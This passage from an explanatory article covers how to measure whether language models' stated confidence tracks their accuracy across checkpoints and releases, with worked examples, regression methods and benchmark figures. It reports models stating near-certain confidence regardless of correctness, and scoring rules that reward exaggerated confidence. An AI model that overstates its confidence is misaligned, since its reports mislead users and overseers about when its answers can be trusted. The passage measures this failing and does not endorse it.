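3. Ask for a confidence report with each answer, so that the report and the outcome come from the same weights.
4. Store the question, checkpoint, report and outcome for every answer.
5. Test one checkpoint twice. The difference between the two tests shows how much of the difference between checkpoints could be noise.
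6. Publish the average report and the accuracy separately, along with measures of calibration and discrimination.

Blandfort and Pawar took the precaution in step 1 by choosing their prompts on one part of the data and running the final test once, on a part they had not used. An evaluator who tries many prompts on the same questions will tend to pick one that happens to suit those questions.

The procedure takes a lot of compute. With 1,000 questions and eight answers per question at each of 14 checkpoints, the model has to generate 112,000 answers. Reweighting stored answers, as Zhou and colleagues did, would reduce this number but would miss any answer the old model never generated.

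### Why a falling ECE can mislead

Suppose a model reports 95% confidence on every question throughout training, while its accuracy rises from 65% to 80%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) halves, from 0.30 to 0.15, although its reported confidence hasn't changed. Something close to this happened in Fan and colleagues' mathematics run.

Ma and colleagues warn that ECE can fall trivially as accuracy improves, so they also measured positive calibration error, which includes only overconfident bins. But this measure has the same problem. In the example, every answer is in an overconfident bin, so positive calibration error also falls from 0.30 to 0.15. Rising accuracy can also increase ECE. If a model keeps reporting 65% confidence while its accuracy rises from 65% to 80%, its ECE goes from zero to 0.15. Plotting average reported confidence and accuracy as separate curves shows which of them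 moved.

ECE is also above zero for a perfectly calibrated model, because it adds up the sizes of chance gaps between confidence and accuracy, so they can't cancel. With 100 answers in a bin and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the average chance gap is about 3 points. A perfectly calibrated model whose reports filled ten such bins would have an ECE of about 0.03 on 1,000 questions. Damani and colleagues found the same ECE for RLCR on HotpotQA, so a better method's advantage would have been hard to detect on that test.

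Small changes in ECE therefore need careful interpretation. In *Phases of Uncertainty*, Durai (2025) tracked calibration during pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Durai trained GPT-2, a small early language model, for 3,000 steps with five random seeds and tested it on held-out Wikipedia text and news articles from a different source. The model did not report its confidence, so confidence here means how concentrated its next-token probabilities were.

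| Steps | Confidence (distance from uniform probabilities) | ECE, Wikipedia text | ECE, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–1,500 | 9.471 | 0.0049 | 0.033 |
| 1,550–2,900 | 9.523 | 0.0058 | 0.040 |
| 2,950–3,000 | 9.529 | 0.0057 | 0.040 |

Confidence rose and calibration got worse in all five runs, and Durai concludes that the last checkpoint is not always the most reliable one to release. On familiar text, the change is less than a tenth of a percentage point, a relative rise of about 18%, although the paper gives 23.4%. The 0.7-point change on news articles is more interesting. Durai doesn't report next-token accuracy beside confidence, so readers can't tell how much each contributed to the growing gap between them.

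### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

The Brier score has the same weakness as ECE, since it also improves when only the answers do. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who ran the rain-forecast experiments with Winkler, showed how to split it into three parts. Group the answers by reported confidence. If group k has nₖ of the N answers, a report of cₖ and an accuracy of aₖ, and the overall accuracy is a, then

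Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

Murphy calls the three terms *reliability*, *resolution* and *uncertainty*. Reliability is the average squared calibration error, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups differ in accuracy, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy. For the ten invented answers scored earlier, with reports of 0.9 and 0.5, the formula gives 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21.

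In weather forecasting, the uncertainty term depends on the climate, but training a language model keeps changing it. The table compares a starting checkpoint with two possible successors. In the first, only the answers have improved. In the second, accuracy is still 65%, but the model now reports 85% confidence on half the questions and 45% on the rest, and both figures match its accuracy on those questions.

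| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 95% on everything | 65% | 0.0900 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.3175 |
| Better answers, same reports | 80% | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1825 |
| Same answers, better reports | 65% | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.2275 | 0.1875 |

The model that still reports 95% on everything has a slightly better Brier score than the one whose reports are perfectly calibrated and informative. The resolution column shows that a user could rely on only the second model to decide what to double-check.

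Resolution can't exceed uncertainty, so it has to shrink as a model approaches perfect accuracy. At an accuracy of 95%, uncertainty is only 0.0475, so a resolution of 0.04 would be 84% of the maximum, compared with 18% at an accuracy of 65%. Comparing this share across checkpoints is safer than comparing raw resolution. The formula is exact only when all the answers in a group have the same reported confidence, and groups with few answers inflate both reliability and resolution.

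### Do the reports change where the success rate changed?

All these measures describe one checkpoint at a time. To test whether reports follow the model, an evaluator can compare two checkpoints question by question. For each question i, let Δpᵢ be the change in success rate and Δcᵢ the change in the average report. She then fits a straight line:

Δcᵢ = α + βΔpᵢ + error

The *tracking slope* β shows how much the report rises, on average, for each point of improvement in the success rate. The intercept α captures a rise that is the same on every question. Suppose the success rate rose by 30 points on half of the questions and stayed the same on the rest:

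| Change in reports where success rose | Change elsewhere | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| +30 points | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| +9 points | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| +15 points | +15 points | 0 | +15 points |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models in the top and third rows both raised their average report by as much as their accuracy rose, so a curve of averages doesn't distinguish them. Only the model with a slope of 1 changed its reports on the questions where its accuracy had changed. The other model's reports seem to reflect only its overall improvement.

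A model with a slope of 1 can still be miscalibrated. If it starts 20 points overconfident on every question, its reports can track changes in its success rate perfectly and leave it just as overconfident. The slope can also be misleading while a model is correcting an earlier error. Suppose a model starts by reporting 95% confidence on everything and ends up perfectly calibrated, while its success rate rises from 40% to 50% on hard questions and from 80% to 95% on easy ones. Its reports fall by 45 points on the hard questions and don't change on the easy ones, which gives a slope of 9. Adding the starting gap, pᵢ − cᵢ at the earlier checkpoint, to the regression as a second variable corrects for this. A model that ends up calibrated then has a coefficient of 1 on both variables.

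### How sampling noise flattens the slope

The evaluator doesn't know the true success rates and has to estimate them from n answers at each checkpoint. Random errors in Δp spread the points out sideways and flatten the fitted line. If V is the variance of the true changes across questions, the expected slope is approximately

β × V / (V + noise), where noise = average of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n

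and p₁ and p₂ are the success rates at the two checkpoints. For a model that tracks perfectly, with success rates near 50% and true changes that have a standard deviation of 15 points, the slope would come out as follows:

| Answers per question at each checkpoint | Expected slope |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.26 |
| 32 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.82 |
| 400 | 0.95 |

With eight answers per question, an evaluator could easily conclude that perfect reports hardly respond to improvement. The calculation assumes that the reports and the success rates come from different outputs. If they come from the same outputs, a sample that happens to have more right answers will probably also have higher reports, which can raise or lower the slope.

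Splitting the answers removes both problems. The evaluator divides each checkpoint's answers at random into halves A and B, and computes

β = Cov(Δc from B, Δp from A) / Cov(Δp from B, Δp from A)

The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel out of both covariances on average. The corrected slope is less precise than the flattened one, and it becomes unstable if the true success rates barely changed. Blandfort and Pawar addressed a similar problem by estimating the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach, given the noise in each measured rate. They excluded tests where behaviour was too noisy or too nearly constant to rank meaningfully.

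### How many questions are enough?

The *mean gap*, which is the average report minus the accuracy, takes less data to measure than the slope. Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift of δ between two checkpoints, at the usual 5% significance level. If she uses different questions for each checkpoint and one answer per question, she needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

questions per checkpoint, where σ is the standard deviation of c − z, the report minus the outcome. With σ = 0.35 and a shift of 3 percentage points, this comes to about 2,100. Since σ² is close to the Brier score when the mean gap is small, this value of σ suits a model with a Brier score of about 0.12. A model with a score of 0.20 would need about 3,500.

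Using the same questions at both checkpoints reduces the number of questions needed, because an unusually hard question lowers both results. The relevant variance is then the variance of the change in each question's gap, which comes from random variation between answers to the same question and from real differences between questions in how far the gap moved. Suppose the variance between answers is 0.05 and the real changes have a standard deviation of 15 points.

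| Design | Questions | Answers per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, one answer each | 2,130 | 2,130 |
| Same questions, one answer each | 1,070 | 1,070 |
| Same questions, 8 answers each | 305 | 2,440 |
| Same questions, 32 answers each | 223 | about 7,100 |

To measure the mean gap, it is better to use extra computing time on more questions than on more answers per question, unless good questions are scarce. Measuring the tracking slope requires many answers per question, so a test set designed for one measurement may be poor for the other. On the same assumptions, a 30-problem test such as AIME, with eight answers per problem, could reliably detect only shifts of about 10 points or more.

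### Scoring each version's reports against each version's results

An evaluator who has stored the reports and results for every question can also compare versions of a released model without rerunning the old ones. She scores each version's average report on a question against every version's results on that question. She uses the average because a report about one particular answer doesn't apply to a different answer from another version.

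Suppose version 2 of a model improves at algebra but not at geometry, and the test has equal numbers of both:

| | Algebra | Geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, success rate | 40% | 70% |
| Version 1, report | 50% | 70% |
| Version 2, success rate | 80% | 70% |
| Version 2, report | 60% | 80% |

The Brier scores are then:

| | Results of version 1 | Results of version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of version 1 | 0.230 | 0.230 |
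| Reports of version 2 | 0.250 | 0.210 |

The diagonal cells from top left to bottom right score each version's reports against its own results, measuring calibration and discrimination together. The top right cell scores the old reports against the new version's results. Cells in the same column share the same results, so any difference between them comes from the reports. Comparing cells along a row is a mistake because the results differ too. Version 1's reports are 30 points too low for version 2's algebra, yet they score 0.230 on both versions because version 2's results are more predictable.

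Each version's reports fit its own results better than the other version's reports do, but this doesn't show knowledge of the current model. Version 2's reports are both 10 points higher than version 1's, although only its algebra improved, so its tracking slope is zero. Adding 15 points to all of version 1's reports, so that their average matches version 2's average accuracy of 75%, would give a score of 0.2075 on version 2's results, and version 2's own reports don't score better. The table therefore needs an extra row for old reports after the best overall shift.

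### Can another model predict the results just as well?

Another useful row contains an unrelated model's predictions. If they score as well as version 2's own reports, those reports may reflect only a general sense of which questions are hard. Blandfort and Pawar tested for this by asking about AI agents in general.

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to judge whether an answer was correct, and found that about 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat simpler methods. Mistral 7B was better than LLaMA-2 7B at telling LLaMA-2 7B's right answers from its wrong ones. To test how much the judgments depended on the question alone, the researchers replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original correctness labels. The resulting model did surprisingly well, but clearly worse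 than one trained on the real answers. They used separate weights for answering and judging, and expected that combining the two in one model would be hard because the correctness labels would change during training.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict each other's success as well as their own. Qwen was better at judging both models when the predictor saw the answer, probably because it knew more of the right answers, but the two were about equal when the predictor saw only the question. Llama predicted its own success on MMLU exam questions with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These figures are weak evidence about self-knowledge, because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly and always predicting "right" would therefore be about as accurate.

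Their other results are more informative. They trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models, including its own, and compared this general predictor with copies that had each learned from a single model's answers:

| Model whose answers were judged | Predictor trained on that model: ECE, AUROC | General predictor: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (itself) | 0.035, 0.835 | 0.021, 0.867 |
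| Phi-3-mini (new to the general predictor) | 0.026, 0.853 | 0.017, 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B (new to the general predictor) | 0.022, 0.876 | 0.029, 0.877 |

Training on other models' mistakes helped Qwen3-8B judge its own answers. The general predictor also worked on two models that were not in its training data, which suggests that a developer could train a predictor on old versions of a model and apply it to the next. It transferred less well to a new kind of question. On TriviaQA its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for a predictor trained on that dataset, but recalibrating it with 5% of the new data lowered this to 0.031.

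Part of this success comes from checking the answer, which transfers easily because a new version doesn't change whether "Paris" is correct. In a test where the general predictor's input was just the question, the chosen option and the model's name, removing the name reduced its AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, so it was relying very little on what it had learned about particular models.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide real self-knowledge. They fitted linear probes to the activations of three models of similar size as each read a question, to predict which questions a given model would get right. Over whole test sets, a probe on another model usually did as well as a probe on the model itself. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so signs that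 one model will succeed are a good substitute for signs that another will.

When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where the two models' results differed, a model's own activations were better in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5%. They found no such advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage grew in the later layers, which would fit the activations reflecting whether the model has retrieved a fact from memory.

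The 5% gap probably overstates the practical benefit. On the selected questions, one model succeeds exactly when the other fails, so a probe that relies on signs of the other model's success is misled. The comparison shows that some information is specific to each model, but part of the gap comes from this harm to the outside probe. The same selection would be useful for successive versions, because an old report goes wrong on the questions where two versions differ.

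There is stronger evidence that models can predict their other behaviour than that they know whether their answers are correct. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. This held for every family tested, including when the outside model was stronger.

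### Published figures for successive releases

Few developers or benchmarks publish calibration for several releases under the same conditions. The largest collection comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built with nearly 1,000 contributors. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the exam. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard lists each model's accuracy and a root-mean-square calibration error, computed from the confidence the model states with its answer. This error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so it is at least as large as the ECE.

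An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives Scale's figures for several named models in February 2026. GPT-5's entry is identifiable from the accuracy of 25.3% in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). That article also gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 38.3%, and the closest entry on Scale's board, at 37.5%, is probably the same model. As before, accuracy plus calibration error sets an upper limit on the average report:

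| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Upper limit on average report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (probable match) | 37.5% | 57 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 96% |

Between the two Gemini releases, calibration error fell by 7 points and accuracy rose by 8. A model that reported 95% confidence on every question in both versions would show almost the same changes, so the apparent improvement in calibration could be entirely due to better answers. GPT-5 Pro is a variant of GPT-5 that uses more computation on each answer, so comparing those two models shows the effect of a setting as much as the effect of a new version.

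Other entries on the board show that models can report lower confidence. One model has an accuracy of 46.50% and a calibration error of 20 points, so its average reported confidence can't be above 67%. Another has nearly the same accuracy, 46.44%, but an error of 51 points. In August 2025, the highest accuracy was 25.3%, with a calibration error of 50 points, according to a Scale AI snapshot of the board. The current leader has an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39 points, so its average reported confidence could still be as high as 94%.

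The exam's design also makes old models look worse than new ones. Human reviewers considered contributors' exact-answer questions only if several leading models of the time had got them wrong. This lowered those models' accuracy and raised their calibration error. Later models weren't used to select questions. Errors in the answer key can make a model look overconfident, because its confident correct answers are marked wrong. The research organization FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. If 10% of the exam's answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly with 100% confidence would have a calibration error of 10 points.

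Test conditions vary too. Scale sets the temperature to zero only where a model allows it, and takes one answer per question, so the results don't show how often a model gets a given question right. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a continually updated offshoot of the exam, after replacing some easy questions with harder ones. Scores on it aren't comparable with scores on the original set. In a separate ranking by Artificial Analysis, the top score of 55.5% belongs to Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback, so it reflects two models combined. Scale's board lists no calibration error for some entries, including Sonnet 5.5.

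Radiology's Last Exam, or RadLE, has changed even more between editions. The first edition had 50 cases. CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reports accuracies of 51% for Gemini, 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. The second edition has 200 cases and asks for a confidence level from 0 to 4, or "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model but did not have the highest score.

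This kind of total depends on both accuracy and confidence, so a later release could score higher without being better calibrated. The rule may also reward exaggeration, as the absolute difference does. If gains and losses are proportional to the stated confidence, a model scores best by stating the highest confidence whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and answering "I don't know" otherwise.

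The Decoder also reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 gives false answers only about half as often as its predecessor, because it declines more questions, while Grok 4.5 has more knowledge than its predecessor but is also more confident in its wrong answers. Neither comparison includes the reports and results for individual questions that a version-by-version table requires.
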